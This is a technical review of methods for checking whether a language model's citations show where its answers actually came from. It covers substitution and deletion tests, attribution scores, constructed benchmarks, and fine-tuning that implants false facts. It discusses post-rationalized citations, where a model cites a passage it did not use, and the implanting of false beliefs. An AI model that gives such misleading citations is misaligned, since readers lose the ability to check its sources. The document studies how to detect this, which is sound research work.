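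The paper's broader conclusion still holds, because even a perfect checker can't distinguish a faithful citation from a post-rationalized one when both passages support the claim. But the near-chance results aren't evidence for that conclusion. They show that these checkers missed contradictions they should have caught, a separate and arguably more worrying problem for anyone who uses them to verify dates.

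### Claims that never receive a label

The protocol needs a number that appears in both the answer and the passages. About 70% of the ASQA answers had one, but only 16.5% of the ELI5 answers and 21.8% of the QAMPARI answers did. The rates therefore describe claims with dates and quantities, not explanations or arguments. The protocol also leaves out names, which earlier substitution tests included. Using nonsensical replacements, Longpre and colleagues found that when a word replaced a number, their model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions similar to its training data. It kept the original less often when the answer was a name. A rate for dates may therefore not apply to people or places.

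Between 19% and 24% of the claims that the script could edit were undetermined. For Qwen2.5-14B, the published figures imply about 545 records, of which 420 received a label. The parametric rate would be about 10% if the other 125 were all contextual and about 33% if they were all parametric. Neither extreme is likely, but the interval of 10.4–16.9% around the published rate covers only sampling error, not the undetermined claims. It also doesn't cover the choice of false value, because Abbas and colleagues tried only one for each claim at each distance.

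### Conflict and agreement

The most serious limitation applies even to a perfectly executed substitution test. The test can tell the two sources apart only because it makes them disagree. In ordinary retrieval, they often agree, and the answer is then the same whichever source the model uses. (They don't always agree. The documents that Kortukov and colleagues used corrected the models' real mistakes, which is one of the main reasons to retrieve documents at all.)

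The test labels the answer the model gives after the passages are changed, but the citation being tested belongs to the original answer. A model that first read 2007 in a passage may fall back on memory when the passage says 1967. The test then labels the claim parametric, although the original citation was faithful. The opposite error occurs if the model first produced 2007 from memory but defers to the passages once they say 1967. In that case the test labels the claim contextual, although the original citation was post-rationalized.

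Labelling post-rationalized citations as contextual may be the more common of these errors. For 191 of 425 claims, Qwen2.5-7B knew the original value but switched to the false one. In the unedited run, it might have taken all 191 from the passages, or none of them. The true share of claims from memory could therefore be anywhere from about zero to roughly half, and the measured 8.2% is neither an upper nor a lower limit. Any result that relies on these labels has the same problem, including the paper's comparison of ten detection methods and its estimate of whether flagging citations is worthwhile.

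Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, argue that conflict-based methods in general fail to separate the source of an answer from the way a model settles a disagreement between sources. To avoid this, they trained a classifier on models' internal activity using cases in which only one source was available. When they applied it to questions that either source could answer, it classified 87.1% of the answers as contextual.

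That suggests that models rely on a passage when it agrees with their memory, which is consistent with older evidence. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024) examined two small models on more than 1,200 known facts and found signs that they relied less on memory when a passage was present. But the 87.1% can't be verified, because nobody has labels for cases where the passage and the model's memory agree. The classifier might be detecting that a useful passage is present, not that the model used it.

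Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran into the same ambiguity in *Context or Knowledge*. In their example, a model gives "Paris" as the capital of France whether its document supports the answer or is irrelevant. When asked afterwards where the answer came from, it names the document in the first case and its own knowledge in the second. They acknowledge that this contrast doesn't establish whether the model used the evidence or only had it. Trinh and colleagues found that four methods that score passages by their influence also couldn't separate the two sources when their contents overlapped.

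Smaller edits don't help. Moving the date by two years instead of thirty makes the false passage more believable, but the model still has to choose between two different years. Without any edit, both sources give 2007, so the test can't show which one the model used.

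## The deletion test: removing passages and measuring the change

Researchers can avoid the conflict that the substitution test creates by removing a passage instead of editing it. They leave the other passages unchanged and measure how much the probability of the model's original answer falls. According to Abbas and colleagues, this is the dominant way to trace an answer back to the text a model received.

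A large drop is good evidence that the passage mattered, but a small one is harder to interpret because the model could have gotten the same fact from another passage or from memory.

### Leave-one-out attribution

The simplest score compares the answer's log-probability with and without one passage:

leave-one-out score = log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages but one)

After deleting a passage, researchers give the model the question, the remaining passages and the original answer, and record the probability it assigns to each token of that answer. The model doesn't generate a new answer. Testing five passages takes six of these runs, called forward passes, one with every passage present and one for each deletion. A passage's score measures how much less likely the original answer becomes without it. A score of zero means that the deletion made no difference, and a negative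 score means that the answer became more likely.

The formula also works for sentences or single words, but each one needs its own pass through the model. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) notes that scoring every part of a long context this way can take orders of magnitude more compute than generating the answer.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues score a statement within a longer answer by the probability of its tokens given everything the model wrote before them. This can hide a passage's effect. Suppose an answer says the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 and later mentions "the 1937 ceremony". Deleting the passage that gave the year will barely change the probability of the second "1937", because the model can copy it from its own earlier sentence.

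### Cheaper estimates

Cohen-Wang and colleagues save forward passes by deleting many sentences at once. Their method, ContextCite, has four steps:

1. Pick a random subset of the sentences to keep, giving every sentence an even chance of staying.
2. Compute the probability p of the original answer from that subset.
3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear model better than probabilities do.
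4. Repeat this for other random subsets, then fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.

Each sentence's score is its weight in the linear model. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets many to exactly zero, which suits the task because usually only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to score 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 99 passes.

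A ContextCite weight measures what a sentence adds when about half of the others are missing, while a leave-one-out score measures what it adds when all of the others are present. This slight difference matters when passages repeat each other.

Liu and colleagues keep the leave-one-out score and make it cheaper to compute. Storing the model's intermediate results for text that comes before a deletion saves about half of the work without changing the scores. Two other shortcuts are approximations:

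- **Deleting paragraphs before sentences.** With ten paragraphs, for example, the method might score each paragraph, keep the best two, and score individual sentences only in those. This assumes that a paragraph's score roughly equals the sum of its sentences' scores. On questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from several documents, the two had a correlation of 0.97.
- **Scoring with a smaller model.** A small model from the same family computes the probabilities of the large model's answer. Small models could discard half of the sources and still keep 90% of the important ones.

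Together, these shortcuts can make attribution more than 300 times faster. They are riskier for questions about provenance than for finding influential text. If two paragraphs state the same fact, each may score low and be dropped before the method examines its sentences. The small model has also probably memorized fewer facts than the large one, so it may depend on a passage that the large model didn't need.

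*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the leave-one-out values of all the tokens in a prompt together. The method gives each token a number from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed), which sets how much of the model's attention to that token is masked. A single backward pass through the model gives the effect of a small change in each token's number. Full deletion is a large change, so the method also needs higher-order corrections, which it estimates by changing all the numbers together in random directions.

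The number of model runs depends on the acceptable error, not on the length of the prompt. Halving the error roughly doubles the number of runs. The guarantee requires the higher-order effects to shrink quickly, a property the paper calls stability. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with stability in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Some ways of implementing the dial would not have this property.

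Another way to save runs is to choose the deletions adaptively. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, keep a running estimate of each sentence's importance and use it to pick the next subset. With 40 runs per HotpotQA answer, deleting the sentence that their method ranked first lowered the log-probability by 0.521 on average, compared with 0.429 for ContextCite. (The two methods used different probability signals, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.)

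All of these evaluations measure how well a method finds text whose removal changes the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also check whether the scores predict the effects of random deletions, and Liu and colleagues compare theirs with exact leave-one-out scores. These are sensible tests of an estimator, but a method could pass them all perfectly and still measure only the effects of deletion. Pan and colleagues also compared their rankings with supporting sentences that people had marked. The top-ranked sentence was one of these for 78% of questions, but such labels don't show whether the model used the sentence.

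### Necessity and sufficiency

*SelfCite* (2025) uses deletion to train better citations. It scores a proposed citation by how much the answer's probability drops without the cited text (necessity) and how well it holds up with only the cited text (sufficiency):

necessity = log p(answer | everything) − log p(answer | everything except the cited text)

sufficiency = log p(answer | only the cited text) − log p(answer | everything)

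The reward is the sum of the two. The terms for the full context cancel, leaving the answer's log-probability given only the cited text minus its log-probability given only the rest of the context. The system generates several candidate citations and keeps the one with the highest reward, which requires no human labels.

Testing for sufficiency can avoid the main weakness of leave-one-out, since a passage can be sufficient even when another one repeats it. But if the model can reliably answer the question without any passage, almost any passage will appear sufficient. Asked who played Apollo Creed, such a model will still name Carl Weathers when its only passage is about Richard Nixon.

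### Two passages with the same fact

An invented example shows how these scores behave when sources overlap. Suppose passages A and B both state the answer, and the model also partly learned it in training. The answer's probability is 0.98 with both passages, 0.97 with either alone, and 0.60 with neither.

| Score | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, for A or B | log 0.98 − log 0.97 ≈ 0.01 | What would the answer lose without this one passage? |
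| Removing both | log 0.98 − log 0.60 ≈ 0.49 | What do the passages together add to memory? |
| Shapley value, for A or B | 0.49 / 2 ≈ 0.245 | What is this passage's fair share of the joint effect? |
| *SelfCite* reward for citing A alone | log 0.97 − log 0.97 = 0 | Does A support the answer better than the remaining text does? |
| *SelfCite* reward for citing both | log 0.98 − log 0.60 ≈ 0.49 | The same question, for A and B together |

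The Shapley value, from game theory, averages what each passage adds to the log-probability over every order in which the passages could be added. Passage A adds about 0.48 if it comes first and about 0.01 if it comes second, so its average is about 0.245. The same holds for B.

These scores are all correct, and they differ because they measure different things. The 0.01 is useful for deciding whether to drop passage A from the prompt, since the model would still give the same answer without it, while the 0.49 is useful for deciding whether retrieval was worthwhile.

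None of them shows where the answer came from. The model could produce the same probabilities whether it copied the answer from A, copied it from B, recalled it, or combined these. The equal Shapley split is especially easy to misread. It gives A and B the same credit because they are interchangeable in the calculation, even if the model took the answer entirely from A.

ContextCite would detect these passages better than leave-one-out. Without the LASSO penalty, its linear model would give each passage a weight of about 1.74 in log-odds, because A makes a large difference in the half of the random subsets that lack B, and vice versa. This advantage shrinks as more passages state the fact. With five, each would make a large difference only when the other four were all missing, which happens in one subset out of 16.

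Memory also limits how high any of these scores can go. A probability can't exceed 1, so if the model would give an answer with probability 0.60 unaided, the passages can add at most log(1/0.60), or about 0.51. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' cutoff, a change by a factor of two, is 0.69. No passage could reach it for this answer unless removing that passage left behind text that misled the model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues want a method to attribute a remembered statement to no part of the context. But applying their cutoff to A and B one at a time would attribute this answer to neither, even if the model had copied it word for word.

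### Remove, replace and duplicate

Real retrieved passages overlap in this way too, though perhaps less often than one might expect. In *CUE-R*, Jain and Vedam (2026) compared three operations on a retrieved passage: removing it, replacing it with a related passage that doesn't support the answer, and adding a second copy. Unlike the methods above, theirs has the model write a new answer each time, report its confidence, and list the passages it used. They preferred to target a passage that the model had listed as used and that was labeled in the dataset as supporting the answer.

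On 200 HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-8B answered 58.5% correctly with the original passages, 28.5% after the removal, 27.0% after the replacement, and 58.5% with the duplicate. On 100 questions, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell similarly, from 69% to 48% after the removal and 49% after the replacement. The replacement lowered accuracy about as much as the removal even though it kept the number of passages the same, so having one fewer passage is unlikely to explain the loss.

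Adding the duplicate did not change Qwen's accuracy but slightly changed which passages the model reported using, so a self-reported source list can change even when the evidence stays the same.

Jain and Vedam looked for redundancy using 51 questions for which the search had found at least two supporting passages. They removed each passage alone and then both, and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer. F1 fell by an average of 0.205 and 0.186 for the single removals and by 0.493 for the double removal. They describe the much larger drop from removing both as evidence that the passages interact.

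Most of that gap has a simpler explanation. In the same table, removing both passages was only 0.046 worse, on average, than whichever single removal hurt more on each question. The more damaging single removal must therefore have had an average effect of about 0.447. On most questions, one of the two passages apparently accounted for nearly all of the effect, but it wasn't always the same one, so the separate averages look small.

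The best evidence of redundancy comes from seven questions (13.7% of cases) in which removing either passage alone did no harm but removing both did. In one, the model had to identify a book series and was given the articles on *Animorphs* and *The Hork-Bajir Chronicles*. It still answered correctly with either article removed, but named the wrong series with both removed. In a leave-one-out test, neither article would have appeared to matter.

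The prompt creates the opposite problem. It required the model to answer only from the context, and after one removal Qwen changed its correct answer about a county's population to "Unknown". A model that had memorized the figure might also answer "Unknown" because of that instruction, so the change doesn't prove that the answer depended entirely on the passage. (Qwen probably hasn't memorized the population of a small Kansas county, but the same could happen with better-known facts.) Scoring the original answer's probability doesn't fully avoid this, because the instruction can also lower the probability of a memorized answer.

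Jain and Vedam accept that their results show sensitivity to an altered prompt rather than causation in the strongest sense. Removing a passage also shortens the prompt and changes how the model spreads its attention over the remaining text.

### Sham deletion

A sham deletion controls for these side effects by removing a passage that shouldn't matter. If removing the supporting passage changes the answer but removing another passage of similar length doesn't, the supporting passage's content probably caused the change.

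Vohra, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?*, included this control in an audit of systems that select a Wikipedia page and then retrieve passages for it. Their questions came from HybridQA, a dataset of tables whose cells link to Wikipedia, so each question had a known passage containing the answer. They chose 64 cases in which a model had earlier answered correctly with that passage and incorrectly without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then answered each question three times under each condition:

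- with all the passages,
- without the linked passage,
- without the passage closest to it in length that didn't contain the answer (possible for 59 of the 64 cases).

Removing the linked passage lowered the share of exactly correct answers by 77.6 percentage points (95% interval 68.8 to 85.4). The sham deletion had no detectable effect. On the 59 cases, accuracy was 96.0% after the sham and 14.7% after the real deletion. The sham condition scored 4 points higher than the intact one, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Failed calls may explain the difference, because Vohra and colleagues scored them as wrong answers and the intact condition had more of them (13 out of 192, compared with 3 out of 177 for the sham).

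This is about as clear as a deletion result can be, but the researchers selected the cases to produce it. They required the model to have failed earlier without the passage, which excluded most questions it could answer from memory or from another passage. Those overdetermined cases make citations hard to assess. Vohra and colleagues say the result applies only to these 64 cases.

The control would be useful in citation tests all the same. Researchers could subtract the sham from the real deletion, much as the attributable rate subtracts the rate with nothing planted:

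corrected score = drop without the cited passage − drop without the sham passage

In the invented example, a leave-one-out score of 0.01 might be no larger than the effect of removing any passage, and the corrected score would show this. The sham passage should ideally match the cited one in position as well as length, since a model may react differently to a gap at the start of the list. Comparison with a sham removal cannot show whether the model used A when B or its memory would have been enough to produce the same answer.

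### Ten methods on the same claims

Abbas and colleagues tested deletion scores against the provenance labels from their substitution test. They scored the same claims with ten methods and measured how well each one distinguished between claims that came from memory and claims that followed the passages.

ConSens measures how unlikely the answer's tokens are under the model, on average, and compares the result with and without the passages. TrustMargin uses differences in likelihood to choose between a model's memory and its retrieved evidence. Jensen–Shannon divergence, in the first row, measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

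| What the method measures | Mean AUROC, six models | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence at the disputed token, with and without passages | 0.789 | 0.756 |
| Change in entropy at the disputed token | 0.788 | 0.779 |
| ConSens | 0.699 | 0.619 |
| Sufficiency | 0.674 | 0.596 |
| Change in the sentence's likelihood | 0.669 | 0.596 |
| Leave-one-out, summed over passages | 0.615 | 0.559 |
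| Leave-one-out, largest passage score | 0.613 | 0.541 |
| Necessity | 0.594 | 0.565 |
| Entailment | 0.514 | 0.526 |
| TrustMargin | 0.462 | 0.512 |

The mean scores include Qwen2.5-0.5B, which made only six claims from memory and on which the top two methods scored highest. Leaving it out lowers the means to about 0.77 for those two methods, about 0.60 for leave-one-out and 0.57 for necessity, so the broad ranking doesn't depend on this model.

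Abbas and colleagues tested ContextCite separately from the ten, on Qwen2.5-7B with 64 random deletions per claim. Its AUROC was 0.507 (interval 0.413 to 0.605), which is no better than guessing and slightly below that of the much simpler leave-one-out score on the same claims. At least on this model, ContextCite didn't reliably give lower scores to remembered statements, as its designers had hoped it would.

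These numbers don't rank published systems, because ContextCite is the only attribution system that Abbas and colleagues ran as released. For the methods in the table, they wrote their own code to compute each method's quantity. The 0.594 for necessity is therefore weak evidence of how well *SelfCite* works, especially as its reward also includes sufficiency. None of the methods was meant to identify provenance, so they may still work well for their intended purposes.

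Abbas and colleagues attribute the weak results to how deletion works. Removing a passage takes away support for every possible value at once, whereas an edit forces the model to choose between two values. If the remaining passages or the model's memory can supply the same value, the drop will be small whichever source the model used.

That explanation fits the invented example well, but it can't be complete, because the two best methods in the table also rely on deletion. They differ from leave-one-out in both how much text they remove and how much of the answer they score, since they remove all the passages and look at a single token. Removing all the passages eliminates redundancy between them, and scoring one token avoids diluting the signal with words that were never in doubt. If the leave-one-out scores cover the whole sentence, as seems likely, scoring only the disputed token might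 improve them considerably, but the table doesn't include leave-one-out with single-token scoring.

The best methods also relied on information an ordinary user wouldn't have, because the substitution test had already identified the disputed token. When Abbas and colleagues instead scored every number in the answer and took the most suspicious one, AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.760 to 0.668. The disputed number ranked first in 51.3% of answers, compared with 26.3% expected by chance.

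### What the model knew and what it used

The top two methods score a claim by how much the passages change the model's prediction. A passage with the first iPhone's 2007 release date changes the prediction little if the model learned that date in training, and a lot if it didn't. The score therefore depends on what the model learned in training, whether or not the model used it in its answer.

Abbas and colleagues checked this by scoring the detector separately on the values that Qwen2.5-7B could produce unaided and those it couldn't.

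| | Claims | From memory | AUROC of the change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model could produce the value unaided | 220 | 29 (13.2%) | 0.651 |
| Model couldn't | 205 | 6 (2.9%) | 0.812 |
| All claims | 425 | 35 (8.2%) | 0.776 |

Claims about known values were over four times as likely to come from memory, so a measure of knowledge will predict the labels to some extent. Even a rule that simply flagged every known value would catch 29 of the 35 claims from memory, though it would also flag 191 of the 390 claims that followed the passages, for an AUROC of about 0.67.

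The detector does worst on the known values, where it would be most useful because these claims could have come from either source. The 0.812 for unknown values is very uncertain because it is based on only six claims from memory.

The paper also reports the entropy at the disputed token when the model is given no passages. On Qwen2.5-7B, this measure had an AUROC of 0.778, practically the same as the 0.776 for the change in entropy. Both measures average 0.77 across the models when the smallest is excluded. A score computed without the passages can't detect whether the model read them, yet it predicted the labels as well as the score that compares the two runs.

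It could do so because, when an edited passage contradicts the model, the model is more likely to answer from memory if that memory is firmly held, so the strength of the memory helps predict the label. When the passage agrees with the model, there is no conflict whose outcome memory strength could predict. Differences in memory strength may also explain why the detector still beats guessing among the known values, since the model holds some of those more firmly than others.

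## Building cases in which the source is known

Researchers can also fix the source of an answer in advance by controlling what a model learns in training and what the passages it is given contain. If an invented fact appears in one passage and nowhere else, a model that states it must have taken it from that passage, unless it guessed. This approach, called controlled contamination, comes from research on explanations of text classifiers. It is harder to apply to citations because it can't identify the source in the cases that matter most for faithfulness.

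### Artificial cues in text classifiers

A text classifier sorts texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Salience methods score each word by its importance to the classifier's decision, and they often disagree. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, show a review in which one method ranked the name "eastwood" highest and two others ranked it lowest. To find out which methods to trust, they built classifiers whose reasons they knew:

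1. They chose a cue, such as the token #0 for one label and #1 for the other. Neither token occurred in the original data.
2. They inserted cues into randomly chosen texts, changed the labels to match, and added these texts to the original data, which made it 20% larger.
3. They trained one model on the mixture and another of the same design on the original data alone.
4. They checked that the first model relied on the cue.
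5. They had each salience method rank the words of new texts that contained cues.
6. They counted how many of the cue tokens came out on top.

Step 4 used a test set in which every text had a cue and only the cue predicted the label. Models trained on the mixture scored at least 99.7%, so the cue was enough for them to predict the label. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, which shows that nothing else in the texts revealed it. On unmodified texts, the models trained on the mixture lost at most 0.6 points of accuracy on average.

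Two harder cues each used a pair of tokens. In one, the indicator counted only if another special token was present, and in the other, the order of the two tokens set the label. The table shows the share of cue tokens that two methods ranked at the top on three datasets. Both methods use the gradient, which measures how much a small change to a word's vector would change the output. LSTM is an older type of network, and BERT is a transformer, like today's language models.

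| Method and model | Single token | Token needing another | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Gradient times input, BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Gradient size, LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient size, BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |

A method that found every single-token cue in the LSTM found as few as 35% of the tokens when the cue had two. The best method for BERT was mediocre for the LSTM, and averaging the parts of BERT's gradient instead of taking its overall size cut precision from about 0.99 to about 0.4. (Each result comes from a single training run.)

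The scores near 0.5 mean that the method found about one of the two tokens. Either the method failed, or it accurately reported that the model relied mostly on one token. The verification doesn't show which, because every text in the test set contained both tokens, so the model could have reached perfect accuracy without using both.

Idahl, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging*, call such cues decoys. They say a good decoy must be simpler or more useful than the patterns already in the data, so that a model adopts it. It should also look natural, unlike an earlier decoy that put the word "text" into positive reviews and produced sentences like "the performances take text the movie to a higher level". People spot such sentences easily, and real data rarely contains them.

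Idahl and colleagues created their own decoy without inserting anything. They deleted every negative review containing "movie" from the training data, so the word became a sign of a positive review. On test reviews containing "movie", the model's accuracy dropped to 47.5%, roughly chance, even though the decoy affected fewer than 3.3% of reviews. They recommend using this kind of drop as evidence that a model has adopted a decoy. The test wouldn't work for #0 and #1, which never occur in ordinary reviews.

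In controlled contamination, researchers decide what the model sees and record it. "Contamination" more often refers to an accident, in which a model has already seen a benchmark's questions or documents in training and nobody knows how much this helps it. *Core-based Hierarchies for Efficient GraphRAG* (2026) prioritizes documents newer than its models' training data for this reason.

### Four combinations of training and retrieval

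Suppose researchers invent a bridge, the Tarnwick Bridge, and decide that it opened in 1954. They can train this fact into a model's weights, put it in a retrieved passage, do both, or do neither. The table gives the source of the answer "1954" in each case.

| | Fact in a passage | Fact in no passage |
|---|---|---|
| **Not trained into the weights** | The passage | Neither, so the model guessed |
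| **Trained into the weights** | Unknown: the passage, memory or both | Memory |

If the fact is only in a passage or only in the model's weights, the source label is certain, provided that the model can't guess the year. If the model often answers 1954 when the fact is in neither, it is guessing, and its correct answers in the other cases aren't reliable evidence of a source.

When the fact is in both the model's training and the passage, either one is enough to produce the answer, as with "Berlin" in the earlier example. Because the researchers trained the fact in and wrote the passage, they know what was available to the model, but not what it used.

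Unfortunately, this is also the only cell in which a citation can be correct but post-rationalized, the hardest failure to detect. (A model could also give a correct but unfaithful citation without relying on memory, by copying the year from one passage and citing another that repeats it.) If the fact is only in the weights, any citation for 1954 is certainly unfaithful, but it is incorrect too, and a reader could catch it by checking the passage. It would still be useful to know how often models attach such citations to remembered facts.

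The check that worked for classifiers doesn't help with the unlabelled cell. Bastings and colleagues could attribute a decision to the cue because the rest of the text didn't help predict the label. Here, the researchers have deliberately given the model another way to reach the answer, so finding out which way it used would require the kind of test they were hoping to validate.

Researchers can tune a score on cases where only one source could have supplied the answer, then apply it to cases where two could have, as Brink and colleagues did, but the labels can't confirm the result in those cases. They can also keep the passages fixed, train the fact into the model, and see how the score changes. A lower score might mean that the method is sensitive to what the model knows, or that the model now uses the passage less.

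### Facts that training could not have supplied

Cases in which the model hasn't been trained on the relevant facts are easy to build. *NeoQA* (2025) uses fictional news events with invented people and organizations, so a model can't answer from memory instead of the supplied articles. This no longer holds for later models that train on the published dataset.

*SynthWorlds* (2025) builds two matching document collections, one about real entities and one that renames those entities but keeps the relations between them. A renamed Vancouver, for example, is still a city named after a person. Comparing a model's scores on the two collections gives an estimate of how much its existing knowledge helps. But this estimate is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show the source of any one answer. A model might also recognize a renamed place from its relations.

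If researchers put an invented year in one passage and the model repeats it, they learn that the model used that passage. They could also put a different marker in each passage, such as a made-up inspection number in passages about a bridge, and see which number the model copies. This would distinguish between passages that otherwise agree, although researchers may learn little from a copied odd number about how the model uses ordinary sentences.

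Testers can use recent events instead of inventing facts, but they have to check the dates. *DeclineCraft* (2026) uses 2,642 wiki pages about the video game Minecraft from before a cutoff date for retrieval, and takes questions that should be unanswerable from 170 newer pages. The dataset excludes older pages that editors later updated. Keeping a newer page out of retrieval doesn't keep its facts out of the model's weights, so the facts must also be newer than the model's own knowledge cutoff.

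Models can score above zero without retrieved passages even when the questions date from after their training cutoffs. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) tested two models on 115 such legal questions. With retrieval from a collection of laws, scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.88. Without retrieval, Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.08–0.11 on legal reasoning and on applying the right version of the law, and ChatGPT 5.1 scored 0.18–0.21. Some of the points scored without retrieval may come from guessing or from older law that still applied.

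A model can also score points on the measure without knowing the fact. *HiFi-RAG* (2025) tested models with a January 2025 cutoff on questions about facts from after February 2025. The advantage of retrieval was 44% on these questions, compared with 16% on the ordinary validation questions. But the published figures imply word-overlap scores of about 0.20 without retrieval and 0.29 with it, because an answer can share words with the reference while getting the fact wrong. A test of provenance should therefore score the invented or recent detail itself.

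Dates can also produce bad labels. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, counted Wikipedia passages from before March 20, 2017 as seen in training and those from after February 1, 2018 as unseen. The tested models came out in 2024, so they had very likely seen much of the newer text too. A detector based on the models' internal activity separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.71–0.95, but it may have detected differences between older and newer passages. Even with accurate labels, as Yu and colleagues stress, having seen a document in training makes recall possible but doesn't show that the model recalled it.

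### A test with passages from the training data

In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues published WMDP-Cyber++, a benchmark which they describe as having ground-truth source labels. It uses real multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and two collections of documents. They fine-tuned models (trained them further) on one collection and held out the other.

For each question, they built a context in four steps:

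1. They split the documents into passages of 500 tokens and searched each collection using the question and its correct answer.
2. GPT-4o rated the top ten passages from each collection for relevance, and the researchers kept the best three from each.
3. They labelled the three from the fine-tuning collection "in-weight" and the three from the other "in-context".
4. They shuffled all six, and GPT-4o rewrote them as one continuous document with markers that preserved the labels.

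This gave 1,987 questions with equal numbers of the two kinds of segment. But every "in-weight" segment is also in the prompt, so it belongs in the cell with both sources. Its label shows that the passage was in the fine-tuning data, but not that the model answered from memory.

The "in-context" label isn't certain either, because the model may have seen a document's facts in its original training even if the document was held out of fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning and without any context, LLaMA3-8B answered 42.2% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-8B answered 53.8%. Guessing among four options would give 25%.

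The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains small additions to a model instead of changing all its weights. After three passes through the data, accuracy without context rose to 76.6% for LLaMA3-8B and 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. This shows that the models learned to answer the questions, but not that they learned the contents of each "in-weight" segment. The paper says in one place that the questions and answers came from the training set, but elsewhere it describes that set as a collection of documents. If the models trained on the questions themselves, they could have learned the answers without learning much from the documents.

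To measure how well attribution methods separate the sources, Trinh and colleagues kept only the questions that a model answered correctly without context after fine-tuning but not before. They tested ContextCite and AttriBoT, described earlier, along with TracLLM and TokenShapley. TracLLM repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the parts with the highest scores. TokenShapley compares the model's internal vectors for the answer with its vectors for the context.

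These methods produce influence scores, so the researchers added rules to convert the scores into source labels. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a segment counted as "in-context" if it had at least an equal share of the total positive score, which is one-sixth when there are six segments. If the scores are 6, 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first two segments have 60% and 30% of the total and count as "in-context". The other four count as "in-weight".

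The rule for ContextCite and TracLLM also uses p, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the model recovers the answer without context. With r as a segment's positive score divided by the highest one, a segment with a positive score counts as "in-context" if

r ≥ p(1 − r), which is the same as r ≥ p / (1 + p).

If the model fully recovers the answer unaided, p is 1 and a segment's score must be at least half the highest score. If p is 0.5, the segment's score must be at least a third of the highest.

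Both rules treat a low score as a sign of memory, but a passage also scores low if it is irrelevant or repeats another passage. Both also label the highest-scoring segment "in-context" whenever its score is positive, even if the model had memorized it.

The resulting labels were correct about half the time, as random labels would be. The best result was 52%, for TokenShapley on LLaMA3-8B. The raw scores had AUROCs of about 0.5 on the two 8B models, so a different threshold wouldn't have helped.

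Trinh and colleagues conclude that the methods can't separate knowledge in the context from knowledge in the weights. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that influence scores don't reveal which passages were in the fine-tuning data. Even a perfect source detector could score 50% on their benchmark. If the model took everything from the prompt, the detector would correctly label all six segments "in-context", and the benchmark would count three of those labels as wrong. If the model answered entirely from memory, the detector would correctly label all six "in-weight", and three would again be counted as wrong.

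Their comparison of the same methods before and after fine-tuning is more informative about citations. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM generally gave lower scores after fine-tuning, as expected if learned knowledge makes the passages less necessary, but TokenShapley's scores barely changed.

The rankings of the segments also changed a lot. Agreement between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. Two random orderings of six segments would average about 0.33, so TracLLM's agreement, at 0.34–0.37, was hardly better than chance. The changes may have come from learning the facts, from fine-tuning in general, or from noise in the methods. Fine-tuning another copy of each model on unrelated text would help separate these explanations.

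The study also measured how much the highest-ranked segment mattered for accuracy before fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, TracLLM's top segment alone gave 86% of the full context's improvement, and removing it lost 44%. For ContextCite, the figures were 53% and 21%. But on other datasets, ContextCite and AttriBoT usually did better on metrics based on changes in log-probability, which are close to what those methods calculate. This supports the earlier concern about validating one deletion score with another.

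### Recently trained facts and the deployed model

Filling the bottom row of the four-way table with invented facts requires training the model on them, and it may use these facts differently from those it learned in its original training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts using 40,000 model-written documents for each, mixed with the same number of ordinary web documents. A model trained on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F could use that temperature in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven.

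The researchers then trained classifiers on a smaller model's internal activity to distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. The classifiers detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's knowledge cutoff. Slocum and colleagues note that a difference in internal activity doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact, because the classifier might be detecting the unusual wording of the generated documents.

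Plausible facts therefore seem best for imitating ordinary memory, but they are also easier to guess. The model already favoured many of the false claims about recent events before any training on them. An arbitrary detail, such as the Tarnwick Bridge's opening year, can be plausible but hard to guess.

Recent training can also leave a model with a weaker memory of a fact. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared encoding recent news in a model's parameters with supplying it as text. One encoding method helped the model answer questions, but much less than the text did, apparently because details were lost. If a model remembers an invented fact only weakly, it may rely on the passage more than it would for a familiar fact. A test built on such facts would then understate how often the model answers from memory.

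Fine-tuning can change more than the chosen fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measured how much more likely a model was to call real entities real than to call invented entities real. After training on documents about false facts, this difference fell from 0.938 to 0.620 for invented entities, while the model's confidence in real ones stayed high. A model that more readily accepts invented entities might also respond differently to a passage about an invented bridge.

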